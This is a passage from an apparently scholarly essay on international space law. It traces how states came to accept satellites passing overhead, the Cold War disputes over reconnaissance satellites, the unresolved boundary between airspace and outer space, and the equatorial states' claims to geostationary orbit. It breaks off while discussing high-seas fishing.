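Members of the UN space committee did not necessarily have much influence. Early space law has a reputation for unusual openness because the committee decided by consensus and the General Assembly adopted the treaty unanimously. Van Eijk, who used records from 18 archives, calls this reputation a "myth of inclusivity".

Nigeria, for example, was enthusiastic about joining the space committee in late 1961 and at first had American and Soviet support. Moscow then vetoed it less than 36 hours before the vote. Sierra Leone took its place, its name written by hand on draft resolutions the UN had already printed. Chad and Morocco joined at the same time. Chad's ambassador, Adam Malick Sow, also represented his country in Washington. A diner in Maryland had refused to serve him on his way to present his credentials at the White House. In June 1962 he was Chad's only delegate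 at a technical meeting in Geneva, and he had to leave two weeks early to prepare for the General Assembly. Van Eijk finds only two recorded speeches by Chad in the committee and its legal subcommittee during the first decade of space law.

The consensus procedure also depended on silence. The chairman treated a proposal as accepted "unless I hear any objection", and a delegate who was absent, or had received the papers late or in the wrong language, could not object. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 declaration in private and agreed to resist amendments from other states, although the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, later told the Assembly's First Committee that it was the product of "public debate on a floodlit stage".

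Three years later the superpowers handled the treaty in much the same way. On 8 December 1966 President William Tubman of Liberia proposed that states refrain, perhaps for five years, from any experiment in space not accepted in advance by international agreement. He did not know that the superpowers had already finished the treaty. The *New York Times* printed the treaty's text the next morning, four days before the UN Secretariat received a copy. Tubman did not claim that existing law required consent, but his speech shows that prior approval still had some support outside the committee.

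This history makes the unanimous votes weaker evidence of *opinio juris*, because some of the governments that cast them had little chance to form a view or change the text. It does not make the resolutions or the treaty invalid, and van Eijk does not dispute that free access is customary law.

India's delegate, Krishna Rao, annoyed both superpowers by demanding, persistently and bluntly, that space be free of all military activity and that states protect it from contamination, but he lost on both. If India had also objected to satellites passing overhead without permission, he could have said so, and nothing in van Eijk's account suggests that he did. The critique therefore weakens the claim that states freely agreed on the limits of the freedom more than it weakens the claim that they accepted the freedom itself.

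### What needed a written text

Silence can explain the right to pass overhead, which the countries below only had to tolerate, but not the ban on appropriation. No state had claimed the Moon by 1961, so other governments had no claim to accept or resist. Letting a foreign satellite pass also does not settle who may own the places it passes through. Ships, for example, have a right of innocent passage through coastal waters that belong to another state.

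Equal freedom for all states also had to be put into words, because the launches of 1957 to 1961 established, at most, what the United States and the Soviet Union were permitted to do. If either had later tried to reserve orbit for itself, a country such as Chad would have had no practice of its own to cite, but it could have cited the principle that space is free for all states.

The same is true of duties. Under the 1963 principles, a state that launches a spacecraft is liable for the damage it does abroad, and countries must return astronauts who land on their territory by accident. Nobody could have inferred either obligation from the lack of protest about Sputnik, which had harmed no one and carried no crew. Governments also had to negotiate the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit separately. According to a UN summary, a delegate told the First Committee in late 1962 that the Charter applied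 to outer space but was not an adequate safeguard against its military use.

But the written texts also depended on earlier practice. Governments declared outer space free without deciding where it begins, and they left out Britain's phrase about free navigation. Article I therefore does not establish by itself that a satellite 215 kilometres above France is in outer space rather than in French airspace. The evidence that it is in outer space is that satellites had been crossing France at such heights for nearly ten years, and the French government signed the treaty without asking for them to stop.

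## Did the tolerance of Sputnik extend to spy satellites?

A satellite's right to pass over France does not necessarily include a right to photograph it. Older law treated passage and observation separately. Under the Paris Convention of 1919, a state could let a foreign aircraft fly over its territory but forbid it to carry cameras. A foreign ship loses its right to pass through a country's coastal waters if its crew spies on the shore, but the country has no legal grounds to object if the crew photographs the same shore from the high seas.

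Sputnik 1 carried a radio transmitter and no camera, so governments that didn't object to it had at most accepted that a satellite may pass overhead. When satellites began to collect intelligence, the Soviet Union objected. In 1962 it proposed a rule that would have let American satellites keep flying over Soviet territory as long as they did not spy on it.

### A proclamation that Eisenhower never issued

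American officials disagreed about spying from orbit before anyone had done it. In 1958 a committee of the House of Representatives asked what the United States should do about a Soviet spy satellite. Lieutenant General Donald Putt, who ran development for the Air Force, favoured "summary destruction". Quarles soon contradicted him, testifying that such a satellite could do no harm in outer space and that "we could not object to it". Terrill points out that Putt had pressed for American reconnaissance satellites since 1950. Putt may not have considered that Moscow could apply his rule to them.

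According to the National Security Council's *Briefing Note for the 374th NSC Meeting* (1958), the Pentagon did not expect a working spy satellite over the Soviet Union before March 1960, but it wanted to start planning eight test launches. On 18 August 1958 Eisenhower approved a general space policy, NSC 5814/1, that expressly covered reconnaissance satellites (National Security Council, 1958). Under the policy, officials were to look urgently for a political framework that would put the use of these satellites in a favourable light.

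In May 1958 Senate testimony released by the NRO, Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, inferred from the lack of protest an "implied agreement" to allow satellites overhead, but only scientific ones and only during the International Geophysical Year. He also thought the United States could rationally claim airspace up to 10,000 miles, high enough to include every satellite launched by then. By that reasoning, no agreement would have covered a spy satellite launched in 1960, and Moscow could have claimed that it was flying in Soviet airspace.

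Around the end of 1958, Becker's department was preparing to take a very different position. It drafted a presidential proclamation declaring reconnaissance satellites lawful, but Eisenhower never issued it.

A proclamation could have had legal value. In 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed American rights over the seabed off the country's coasts. Other governments copied him, and by 1958 states had written such rights into a treaty. A proclamation would also have made the definite legal claim that Moscow never made for Sputnik. But it would have invited every government to reply, and the Soviet Union would probably have protested. In the spring of 1959, when officials were discussing passage for harmless space vehicles, Quarles also advised against any unilateral statement that would bind only the United States and might limit its freedom of action.

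The official position became more tentative during 1959. In March a board under the National Security Council planned to promote a right of passage for any orbiting object "not equipped to inflict injury or damage". That wording would have suited Washington well, because it would have excluded bombs but allowed spy satellites, which carried only cameras. In December the National Security Council's *NSC 5918* (1959) merely told officials to consider this right as a possible American position. The same policy called for using reconnaissance satellites as soon as reasonably practicable. The fuller text, the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1959), also suggested that satellites might one day be used to police agreements on arms control and nuclear tests.

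### Corona and the cost of secrecy

In August 1960 a satellite from the CIA's Corona programme photographed the Soviet Union and sent the film back to Earth in a capsule. According to Richelson's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (2007), the one-day flight produced more pictures of Soviet territory than the U-2 had in four years. Officially, the satellite belonged to a scientific series called Discoverer. Two months earlier the Navy's GRAB satellite had begun to pick up signals from Soviet radars. Eisenhower was so worried about a Soviet reaction that each use of GRAB over the Soviet Union needed his personal approval.

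At first, the Air Force talked openly about a separate reconnaissance satellite called Samos. But within a week of John F. Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, the Pentagon was planning a "severe reduction" in what it told the press about the next Samos launch. In a directive of 23 March 1962, it classified the details of all military space programmes. It reasoned that keeping only some launches secret would show everyone which ones mattered.

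Richard Leghorn, whose company built Corona's camera, argued in April 1959 that secrecy was a political mistake because it made people think of satellites as espionage, the worst possible context for defending them. Intelligence analysts concluded in August 1960 that open acknowledgement would compel Moscow to react. Both arguments were reasonable, but the U-2 affair favoured the analysts, since Khrushchev had made much of Washington's public admission that the flight was a spying mission.

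Secrecy also weakened any legal argument based on states' silence. Moscow knew roughly what the Americans were doing, but many other governments did not, so the silence of Ghana or Brazil about Corona is much weaker evidence of acceptance than their silence about Sputnik.

### The argument from weather satellites

In May 1962 Kennedy ordered a review to make sure that negotiations over space did not restrict American reconnaissance. The resulting committee included officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and NASA. Nitze, Charyk and colleagues (1962), in *Report by the Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy*, admitted that there was "no settled regime of law" for activities in outer space. They thought the better legal case was for reconnaissance, and gave three arguments:

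1. An unarmed satellite neither uses force nor threatens it, so it does not violate the UN Charter.
2. States may freely observe foreign territory from outside it, as ships do from the high seas, and nobody owns outer space.
3. No government had objected to photography by astronauts or by the Tiros weather satellites, which helped to show that photographic satellites "of any kind" were permissible.

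The third argument, that tolerance of a harmless case extends to a contested one, is the weakest. The committee conceded "a difference in the degree of performance", but this understated the gap. The ordinary camera on Tiros could make out features about 3 kilometres across, enough to follow a storm. The first Corona pictures showed objects about 12 metres across, enough to find an airfield and see the larger aircraft on it. Accepting the first kind of picture did not mean agreeing to the second. The claim that nobody had objected was true only in a formal sense, because the Soviet press had attacked Tiros.

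The high-seas argument is much better because it does not depend on how harmless the first satellites were. If a satellite is outside national territory, the country below has no more right to stop its camera than to stop one on a ship on the high seas. But this assumes that outer space begins below the satellite's orbit, and a government that had accepted Sputnik only because it was harmless could reject that assumption.

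In a memorandum of August 1961, Britain had suggested another justification for reconnaissance satellites, the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Air Force's assistant judge advocate general agreed. This would have been a narrower basis, since a state that pleads self-defence seems to admit that its conduct needs an excuse.

The committee did not trust legal arguments alone, and it doubted that the United States could win wide support at the UN for an explicit right to reconnaissance from space. Japan was reluctant to host American tracking stations because it suspected a military purpose, and some groups in Nigeria and Zanzibar thought such stations were incompatible with neutrality. Nigeria's station at Kano is therefore good evidence that its government accepted civilian spaceflight, but not that it accepted spying.

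Kennedy approved most of the committee's advice on 10 July 1962. The National Security Council (1962) recorded the resulting policy. Officials were to avoid the word "reconnaissance" in public and speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites. They were also to study whether occasionally calling weather satellites "photographic" would help the public accept photography from space. They could brief selected allies and neutrals, but only orally. The government would keep registering its launches and would not publicly deny conducting reconnaissance. Dickey (2020) describes this use of terminology as one way American officials sought legal acceptance for their activities in space. The officials were trying to make the harmless and the contested satellites look like a single category, which would have been unnecessary if the tolerance of Sputnik already covered both.

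### Two Soviet drafts

The Soviet Union put its proposal to the first session of the UN space committee's legal subcommittee, which met in Geneva from 28 May to 20 June 1962. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962), the delegates did not agree on any of the proposals before them. The Soviet Union submitted a revised version on 16 April 1963. Christol prints both texts, and a comparison shows where Moscow was willing to move:

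| Subject | 1962 draft | April 1963 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Use of outer space | Free for all states, with equal rights | Unchanged |
| Sovereignty | No state may claim it | No state can acquire it by use, occupation or any other means |
| War propaganda from space | "Shall be prohibited" | "Inadmissible" |
| Measures that might hinder other countries' peaceful activities | Only after discussion and agreement with them | Unchanged in substance |
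| Who may operate in space | Only states | Only states, but they may act through international organisations |
| Damage caused abroad | No rule | The state responsible for the activity is liable |
| Collecting intelligence by satellite | "Incompatible with the objectives of mankind" (paragraph 8) | The same words (paragraph 9) |

Several of the revisions brought the Soviet draft closer to Western proposals. The new wording on sovereignty closely follows a British draft of December 1962, and the United States had proposed a rule on liability in the same month. The only change on intelligence was from "foreign States" to "a foreign State". As late as April 1963, Moscow was compromising on several other subjects but not on intelligence.

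The Soviet Union's 1962 draft would have prohibited war propaganda outright, but it described satellite spying only as incompatible with mankind's objectives. A separate Soviet draft on rescuing astronauts proposed a more concrete penalty. Countries would return foreign spacecraft that landed on their territory, unless they found equipment on board for gathering intelligence on another state.

Both drafts declared outer space free for all states, and neither restricted passage or required a satellite's owner to ask permission from the countries below. The Soviet Union could hardly have argued otherwise after Sputnik. It objected to the purpose of spy flights, arguing that espionage interferes in a country's internal affairs and is therefore unlawful wherever the spy is. *Surveillance from Space*, an American article published in Air & Space Forces Magazine at the time of the dispute, notes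 that every major power practised espionage anyway.

Leonard Meeker, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, argued in a 1963 talk at McGill University that observation was one of the uses of space that the General Assembly had declared free in 1961. Most of his examples were civilian: satellites could spot forest fires, track icebergs and measure snow to predict the water supply for irrigation. The examples were genuine, but they did not address the Soviet complaint, which was about missile sites.

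### When and why did Moscow give up the clause?

The Soviet Union dropped its explicit demand in the autumn of 1963. Black, Khan and Young date the change to 17 October, when the General Assembly called on states not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, but that resolution does not mention reconnaissance. The declaration of 13 December gives a firmer date, because it was the first agreed text on the subjects of the Soviet draft and Moscow accepted it without the clause.

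One explanation is that the Soviet Union had acquired spy satellites of its own. The first successful one, a camera satellite called Zenit, flew on 26 April 1962 under the cover name Cosmos 4. That would explain the outcome better than the timing, because Soviet diplomats proposed the ban several weeks after that flight and again a year later. They may have seen it as an easy way to embarrass the Americans, who depended more on satellites because the Soviet Union was a closed society. As Zenit flights became routine, Moscow would have lost more from a ban. In 1964 Khrushchev boasted to an American visitor that he had satellite photographs of American bases.

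Moscow also had no good way to enforce a ban. American officials feared that the Soviet Union might be able to attack satellites by 1963, but no Soviet weapon intercepted a target in orbit until 1968. But weakness alone does not explain why the Soviet Union stopped demanding a ban. It had protested against U-2 flights when it could not shoot the planes down, and a legal ban is most attractive to a government that has no better defence.

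Relations between the superpowers also improved in the summer of 1963. In the memorandum *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, Cleveland and Meeker (1963) recommended a new approach to Moscow, citing progress in the nuclear test ban talks and the Soviet quarrel with China. The Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, was reportedly "eager for consultations" on space law. The Soviet Union gave up its clauses on intelligence and war propaganda in the resulting declaration, which allowed private companies to operate in space if their governments supervised them. The Soviet demand for agreement before any potentially harmful activity was reduced to a duty to consult. In return, Moscow got a declaration that drew on much of its draft, at a time when it wanted to show that agreements with Washington were possible.

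There is little evidence that Soviet leaders gave up the clause in 1963 because satellites could help check arms agreements, so this is a weaker explanation. American officials had seen by 1959 that satellites could do some of the work of foreign inspectors, whom the Soviet Union had long refused to admit. But the orbital weapons ban of October 1963 had no system of verification.

The change was also less complete than it looked. Colonel Ned Hand, an Air Force lawyer on the American delegation, reported in *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee* (Hand, 1965) that the Soviet bloc had given up the specific wording and was pursuing the same objection through general phrases. In 1964 the Soviet Union proposed that countries should return only those astronauts and spacecraft whose launch had been "in accordance with" the 1963 declaration. Since the declaration requires states to use space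 for the benefit of all mankind, the Soviet Union could say that a spy satellite did not qualify. Hungary wanted stricter liability for "unlawful" activities in space. Its delegate argued in 1965 that astronauts on hostile missions were merely soldiers or spies, whom a country need not send home.

India and Mexico also wanted the rescue agreement to cover only peaceful activities, and Hand worried that the Soviet bloc, the neutral countries and the newly independent states might together pass a UN resolution against observation satellites. He complained that the Americans were left defending "our right to peek". His fears proved exaggerated. The rescue agreement of 1968 makes no exception for spy satellites. A version of Hungary's clause survived in the liability convention of 1972, but it refers only to activities that violate international law and does not mention intelligence. Still, in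 the autumn of 1965, eight years after Sputnik and five years after the first Corona pictures, Hand, a well-informed American lawyer, did not believe the right to photograph was secure.

Sputnik had still given the Americans an important advantage. If states had insisted on consent for every flight, Corona would have been illegal with or without a camera, and Moscow would not have needed a special rule. Because free passage was already the default, the Soviet Union had to propose a new prohibition and persuade the United States to accept it. Under a theory of tacit consent, one would expect this default to have stopped Moscow from objecting to spying, but it did not. Moscow accepted American photography only when the Soviet Union was doing the same thing and had more to gain from other agreements than from a ban.

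### A promise not to interfere

The two governments made this acceptance explicit in 1972. On 26 May they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side would check the other's compliance through its own "national technical means of verification" rather than by sending inspectors to count silos. The phrase covers satellites as well as instruments such as radars and listening stations outside the other country.

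Article XII of the ABM Treaty has three parts, which the interim agreement repeats. Each side uses its technical means to check the other's compliance, in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. Neither may interfere with the other's means when they are used in this way. Neither may deliberately conceal things to obstruct verification, although it need not change its normal methods of building and repairing weapons.

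Ten years earlier, Moscow had called satellite spying incompatible with mankind's objectives, but it now promised not to interfere with American satellites or hide certain weapons from them. The promise was in its own interest because Soviet satellites had the same protection and neither side could have trusted the limits without a way to check them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* lists verification, early warning and crisis management among the military uses of space that governments generally accepted as peaceful.

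The negotiators did not put the word "satellite" in the article. The United States still refused to admit officially that it had reconnaissance satellites, and declassified their existence only in 1978, six years after signing a treaty that protected them. The protection bound only two states, covered only verification of those agreements, and left open what the general principles of international law required. The ABM Treaty's protection lapsed when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

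### The countries in the pictures

Most countries had no reconnaissance satellites and no part in the bargain of 1972. That same year NASA launched Landsat 1, a civilian satellite that photographed crops, forests and rock formations around the world, and this revived the question of consent. Developing countries feared that foreign companies would know more about their minerals than they themselves did. In 1974 Argentina and Brazil proposed that a state should need permission to survey another state's natural resources from orbit. France and the Soviet Union suggested that states could take satellite pictures freely but should not publish information about another state's resources without its consent.

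The United States opposed both restrictions, and after more than a decade of negotiation the General Assembly adopted fifteen principles on remote sensing without a vote on 3 December 1986. The principles do not require a country's consent to take pictures of its territory or distribute them, but they entitle that country to the data on a non-discriminatory basis and at a reasonable cost. The state operating the satellite must respect other countries' sovereignty over their resources and not harm their legitimate rights and interests.

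Under the principles, as under the Sputnik precedent, a country cannot forbid a satellite from flying over it. But this time the countries below received something in return, though less than they had openly demanded. The principles are not a binding treaty, and they define remote sensing as observation for managing natural resources, land use and the environment, which excludes military reconnaissance. A government can therefore use them to ask to buy a foreign satellite's pictures of its wheat fields, but not a spy satellite's pictures of its airbases.

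## What did the precedent leave unsettled?

Governments accepted satellites overhead without agreeing where airspace ends and outer space begins, and they still have not agreed. In *The Development of International Law and the Peaceful Uses for Outer Space* (2011), Abdul Koroma, then a judge at the International Court of Justice, pointed out that no space treaty authoritatively defines outer space. He wrote that some states and scholars favoured boundaries at altitudes of roughly 80 to 110 kilometres. He thought governments avoided a binding definition partly because it might restrict what they do in space.

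The gap has caused little trouble for ordinary satellites, nearly all of which fly well above 110 kilometres. It matters more for craft that fly lower or pass through the air on their way to and from orbit. A group of equatorial countries also used it in 1976 to claim part of a much higher orbit.

### A line or a purpose

Under the spatial approach, the applicable law depends on height, and a state has sovereignty up to some line and none above it. Under the functional approach, it depends on the kind of activity, so space law governs the whole of an attempt to put an object into space, including the part that takes place in the air.

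The usual candidate for the boundary between airspace and outer space is 100 kilometres, often called the Kármán line after the engineer Theodore von Kármán. As the air thins, a winged craft has to fly faster to stay up, until it reaches the speed at which it would stay in orbit without wings. At 100 kilometres, even at an orbital speed of 7.8 kilometres per second, a square metre of wing can lift only about 2 kilograms. At 80 kilometres it can lift about 60, while an airliner needs about 600. The height at which wings become useless therefore depends on how light the craft is, so lawyers have to choose a boundary from a range of physically plausible heights.

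Another candidate for the limit is the lowest height at which a satellite can orbit, where Bin Cheng's version of the rule would put it. But that height keeps falling. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its Eighteenth Session* (1979), opponents of a boundary were already pointing out that past estimates of that height had been too high. Canada gave the same body more recent figures on 16 April 2026, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. For about a month, an American Gambit satellite came down to between 125 and 135 kilometres on each orbit, and by some reports to 112. A Chinese satellite kept to a nearly circular orbit at 124 kilometres. Canada added that engines that take in the surrounding thin air might make even lower orbits stable.

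If the lowest orbit marked the legal boundary, a country with an engine that could keep a satellite in a lower orbit could reduce the height of every other country's airspace just by using it. The countries below would then have good reason to protest against the first such satellite, even if it was harmless.

France prefers the functional approach and told the same meeting that whether something is a space activity does not depend on its altitude. The treaties partly support this view. Under the 1972 liability convention, a launching state pays for damage on the ground whether its rocket fails in the air or in orbit. Mexico used similar reasoning to protect the countries below, arguing that space law also covers test launches because their effects can reach other states' territory.

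But this mostly leaves open whether a rocket has a right to cross foreign airspace. If a rocket crosses a foreign country at 60 kilometres and drops a fuel tank on a village, the launching state owes compensation whether or not the rocket had a right to be there. To establish that right, a functionalist has to add that a country's sovereignty over its airspace gives way to space activities within it, and no space treaty contains such a rule.

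### Sixty years on the agenda

The UN's first space committee decided in 1959 that the boundary between airspace and outer space could be settled later. The Legal Subcommittee was discussing the definition of outer space by July 1967, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Eightieth Meeting* (1967). In 1979 the Soviet Union proposed that states treat everything above 100 or 110 kilometres as outer space and fix the boundary by treaty at or below that height. Other delegations replied that nobody had identified a practical problem that a boundary would solve. In April 2026 Russia still recommended a limit of 110 kilometres, and the United States still replied that the lack of one had caused no difficulty. The American delegate added that the country's aviation regulator had licensed more than 1,000 commercial launches and re-entries without a defined boundary.

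States have kept postponing a decision on where airspace ends because waiting causes few problems and deciding would be risky. Aircraft and balloons rarely go above 50 kilometres and satellites rarely go below 150, so few craft spend more than minutes in between. If states set the line too high, some satellites would be trespassing in foreign airspace, and if they set it too low, they would give up sovereignty over a region whose future uses nobody can foresee. The subcommittee also works by consensus, so a few determined members can block a decision.

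The American argument is sound for satellites. It is less convincing as proof that nobody has been wronged, because a country that cannot track objects at 90 kilometres is unlikely to report a problem with them.

At the UN Legal Subcommittee's May 2025 session, some delegations wanted to drop the question of where outer space begins from the agenda, while others said that lack of progress was no reason to stop, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025). The working group on the boundary was not ready to make new decisions and will next meet in 2027. In April 2026, the United States, Canada and France opposed a definition. Russia, Ecuador and Indonesia wanted one, and Pakistan called a clear boundary essential, although it had not adopted one itself. Brazil and Mexico held a lunchtime event to mark the topic's 60 years on the agenda,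 according to the programme in UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026).

Some countries have set their own boundaries in national law. Indonesia told the subcommittee that a 2025 law gives its airspace precise vertical limits, and Mexico noted that other countries' laws use 100 kilometres. If enough states did this, their laws might become the state practice that establishes a customary boundary. The American delegate tried to prevent that by saying that definitions used by US states and agencies, for tax purposes for example, are not evidence of international law. Pakistan said the same about national definitions in general. Both countries were reserving their rights, which few governments did in October 1957.

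### The Bogotá Declaration

A satellite orbiting 35,786 kilometres above the equator goes round the Earth in 23 hours and 56 minutes, the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it stays above the same spot. (Putting 86,164 seconds into the formula used earlier for Sputnik's orbit gives a distance of 42,164 kilometres from the Earth's centre.) An antenna on the ground can point at it permanently, which makes this geostationary orbit well suited to communications. But there is only one such ring, and satellites that use the same frequencies have to keep apart or their signals interfere.

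On 3 December 1976, in Bogotá, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire declared that the parts of the ring above their territory belonged to them. Their argument was roughly this:

1. No treaty defines outer space, so the ban on appropriating it does not necessarily apply to this orbit.
2. The orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, which makes it a physical feature of the planet and not a part of outer space.
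3. It is a scarce natural resource, and the United Nations has recognised that states have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources.
4. Anyone who wants to station a satellite above an equatorial country therefore needs that country's permission.

The seven governments accepted that satellites could pass overhead, as Sputnik had, and objected only to those that stayed there. The distinction is reasonable, since a foreign ship may sail through a country's coastal waters but may not normally anchor there for years. They also complained that the few countries able to reach the orbit were in effect dividing it among themselves, and they denied that satellites already in place had acquired any rights.

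By 1979 the opposing delegations had settled on the reply that the orbit is inseparable from outer space, so no state can acquire it by claiming sovereignty or by using it. On this view, the satellites' owners also gained no ownership of the positions their satellites occupied.

The gravity argument is the weakest part of the equatorial states' case, because the Earth's gravity also holds every other satellite and the Moon in orbit. The scarcity of positions in geostationary orbit is a better reason to share the orbit than to let states own it. The equatorial states had a fair point that outer space had no agreed definition, but the serious proposals by then put its lower boundary near 100 kilometres, and the geostationary orbit is more than 350 times as high.

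The Outer Space Treaty did not settle the matter by itself, since only two of the seven claimant states, Ecuador and Uganda, had joined it. Against the other five, the opposing states had to rely on customary law, and the claim came late, which weakened it. Colombia first raised it at the United Nations in 1975, although the American satellite Syncom 3 had reached geostationary orbit in August 1964. All seven governments had also belonged to the General Assembly in December 1966, when it unanimously endorsed the treaty and its ban on appropriation. By 1975 the customary rule had probably formed, so it was too late for a state to exempt itself by objecting.

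Kenya has the best excuse for not objecting earlier. It became independent the day before the Assembly adopted the space principles of 1963 and joined the United Nations three days after, so it voted on neither of the early resolutions. But it had a vote in 1966, when the Assembly approved the Outer Space Treaty, and ten more years to object. In 1975 NASA moved a satellite, ATS-6, to a position above Kenya to broadcast television to Indian villages, and Kenya signed the Bogotá Declaration a few months after the satellite had left.

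The equatorial states' silence alone would have been weaker evidence against their claim. Most early geostationary satellites were above the oceans, where these states claimed nothing, so the states had had few occasions to protest. Their claim failed because there was the vote as well as the silence, and because they could neither remove a satellite nor persuade its owner to ask permission.

They did win some concessions. In 1982 the members of the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates orbital positions, agreed to take account of the "geographical situation of particular countries". A 1988 plan reserved at least one position for every member. As with satellite images, the countries below got a share but could not veto what others did.

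The claim to sovereignty over the geostationary orbit has not quite disappeared. Colombia's 1991 constitution still counts a segment of the orbit as part of the country, subject to international law. In May 2025 one delegation, which the United Nations report does not name, asked users of the orbit to respect states' "sovereign rights" over it. Most of those unhappy about the orbit now make a more modest complaint. In April 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Chile warned that overcrowding could lead to "de facto appropriation" but did not claim any part of the orbit.

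The freedom to orbit came to cover both spy satellites and satellites that hover over a country for years, though the two are equally unlike Sputnik. That favours Cheng's view that the freedom depends on where a satellite is rather than on what the states below had tolerated in 1957.

### Going up and coming down

A rocket usually climbs past 100 kilometres within a few minutes, while it is still above its own country or the sea. It is harder to keep a returning spacecraft from passing low over other countries. The American space shuttle began its descent through the atmosphere about 8,000 kilometres from the runway, and on some approaches to Florida it crossed Central America well below 100 kilometres.

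It is doubtful whether a state has a right to fly through foreign airspace on the way to orbit or back to its own territory. The Soviet proposal of 1979 provided that states would "retain the right" to cross other countries below the boundary on such flights, which implies that the right already existed. But in a later draft report of the United Nations subcommittee, one delegation suggested that a right of innocent passage "be envisaged", as if there were none yet. The committee of 1959 had advised launching states to make arrangements with the countries concerned, and they would hardly need to if they already had a right of way.

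State practice does not settle the question either. Some governments have let such flights pass, but others may not have known about them. Even the Soviet text would not have covered a capsule that landed in a third country.

Spaceplanes raise a further problem because they can leave the atmosphere without going into orbit. In 2004 a carrier aircraft released SpaceShipOne, the first privately funded craft to reach space. It climbed under rocket power to just over 100 kilometres, then glided back to its runway. The air supported it during the glide, as it does an aircraft, but not at the top of its climb. Under the spatial approach, it changed legal regimes twice in one flight. The functional approach is not obviously better, since the flight was not meant to place anything in orbit.

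SpaceShipOne took off and landed in California, so no foreign government had to take a position on its flight. If a company flew passengers between continents on a similar arc and crossed a third country at a height of 90 kilometres, that country's government would have to take one. Sputnik is a poor precedent for such a flight, which would never complete an orbit. *Suborbital Flights and the Delimitation of Airspace vis-à-vis Outer Space* (2018) considers "near space" as a path to a new regime, an idea similar to John Cooper's contiguous zone of 1956. Russia told the subcommittee in 2026 that it opposes any intermediate layer between airspace and outer space.

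### The balloon of February 2023

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted over Alaska and Canada and into the continental United States, where people in Montana saw it. It flew at about 18 to 20 kilometres. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down with a missile just off the coast of South Carolina, inside American airspace.

American officials called the Chinese balloon a surveillance balloon and its flight a violation of sovereignty. The Chinese government said it was a civilian airship for weather research that the wind had blown off course. It expressed regret, and after the United States shot the balloon down, it protested that this was an overreaction. But it did not argue that the balloon had been in outer space or had a right to fly where it did. The lack of an upper limit on airspace therefore created no doubt about the law at 20 kilometres, which was the same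 as for the American camera balloons of 1956.

Chinese reconnaissance satellites also pass regularly over Montana, with a much clearer right to do so. If spying were the deciding factor, the law would treat the balloon and the satellites alike. The balloon was unlawful because it was in US airspace, and it would have been unlawful even if China's account of its purpose were true.

The affair also shows the limits of treating silence as consent. American officials said the military had not detected earlier Chinese balloons as they crossed the country, so China could not have relied on the lack of protest about those flights.

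### How much is settled?

The narrowest rule the evidence supports is that an object orbiting the Earth at about 200 kilometres or higher may pass over any country without its consent. Sputnik began above that height and sank below it only as its orbit decayed, and most satellites since have orbited above it. This rule leaves a wide margin for sovereignty, since Russia would put the boundary of space no higher than 110 kilometres and France spoke of a range between 100 and 120. The freedom probably extends down to about 120 kilometres, but few satellites have flown that low for long, and many governments may not have noticed them. A government would still have a respectable case for requiring its consent below that height, and for any craft that is still climbing, already descending or never going into orbit.

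## Can a freedom that grew from tolerance be limited later?

States can limit the freedom to orbit, and by 1967 they had done so. Any state may send a satellite over any other, but the parties to the Outer Space Treaty may not put a nuclear weapon on board. The freedom's origin in tolerance did not prevent this limit. In resolution 1721 of 1961, which Christol reprints, the General Assembly called outer space free "in conformity with international law", and governments can change international law. How difficult a change is depends on which states have to agree to it and what they would lose.

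### How states change an accepted rule

The most direct way to limit such a freedom is a treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, so one restricting satellites does little if the countries that launch them stay out. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which tried to clarify that the ban on appropriation covers resource extraction, failed for this reason. According to Sandler's *Governing Outer Space* (2025), only a handful of states ratified it, none of them a space power. Sandler also thinks it unrealistic to expect the 110-plus parties to the Outer Space Treaty to agree on an amendment. The paper instead proposes regular conferences where the parties would agree on what the treaty's vague terms mean, which could tighten the rules without amending the treaty.

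Custom can also change through new custom. A government acts against the existing rule and claims a right to do so, other governments copy it, and those that object eventually stop. At first, this looks like a violation. Gotlieb and Dalfen (1973), in *National Jurisdiction and International Responsibility*, quote the jurist Julius Stone, who thought lawyers would have to live with the difficulty of telling "merely outrageous breaches" from the first signs of legal change.

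The International Court of Justice (ICJ) said in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a customary rule may change if a state claims a new exception to it and other states share that view. But a state that breaks the rule and defends itself by denying the facts or pleading an existing exception confirms the rule. A government that wants to change custom therefore has to say openly that it is doing something new and is entitled to do it.

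A persistent objector is a state that escapes a customary rule by opposing it while it forms. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* treats this as an exceptional case. Other states have to know of the objection, and the exemption lasts only while the state keeps objecting. In the 1951 *Fisheries* case, the ICJ held that even if a general rule limited the width of closed bays to ten miles, it could not apply to Norway, which had always resisted it.

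For satellites, this exemption now mostly helps the states that launch them. A country that wants to stop foreign satellites from passing overhead is decades too late to object, and the signatories of the Bogotá Declaration were already too late in 1976. But if a new custom began to restrict some use of orbit, a space power could object from the first day and continue that use. New custom is therefore a weak way to restrain the states whose conduct it is meant to stop, unless others can penalize them for objecting.

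### Fishing and the 200-mile zone

Coastal states have limited one freedom that grew from tolerance, the freedom to fish on the high seas. For some three centuries boats of any nation could fish there, and in most places the high seas began three nautical miles from shore. In 1947 Chile and Peru each claimed control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres). Chile wanted to protect its whaling companies, and its advisers apparently took the distance from a magazine's map of a wartime neutrality zone.

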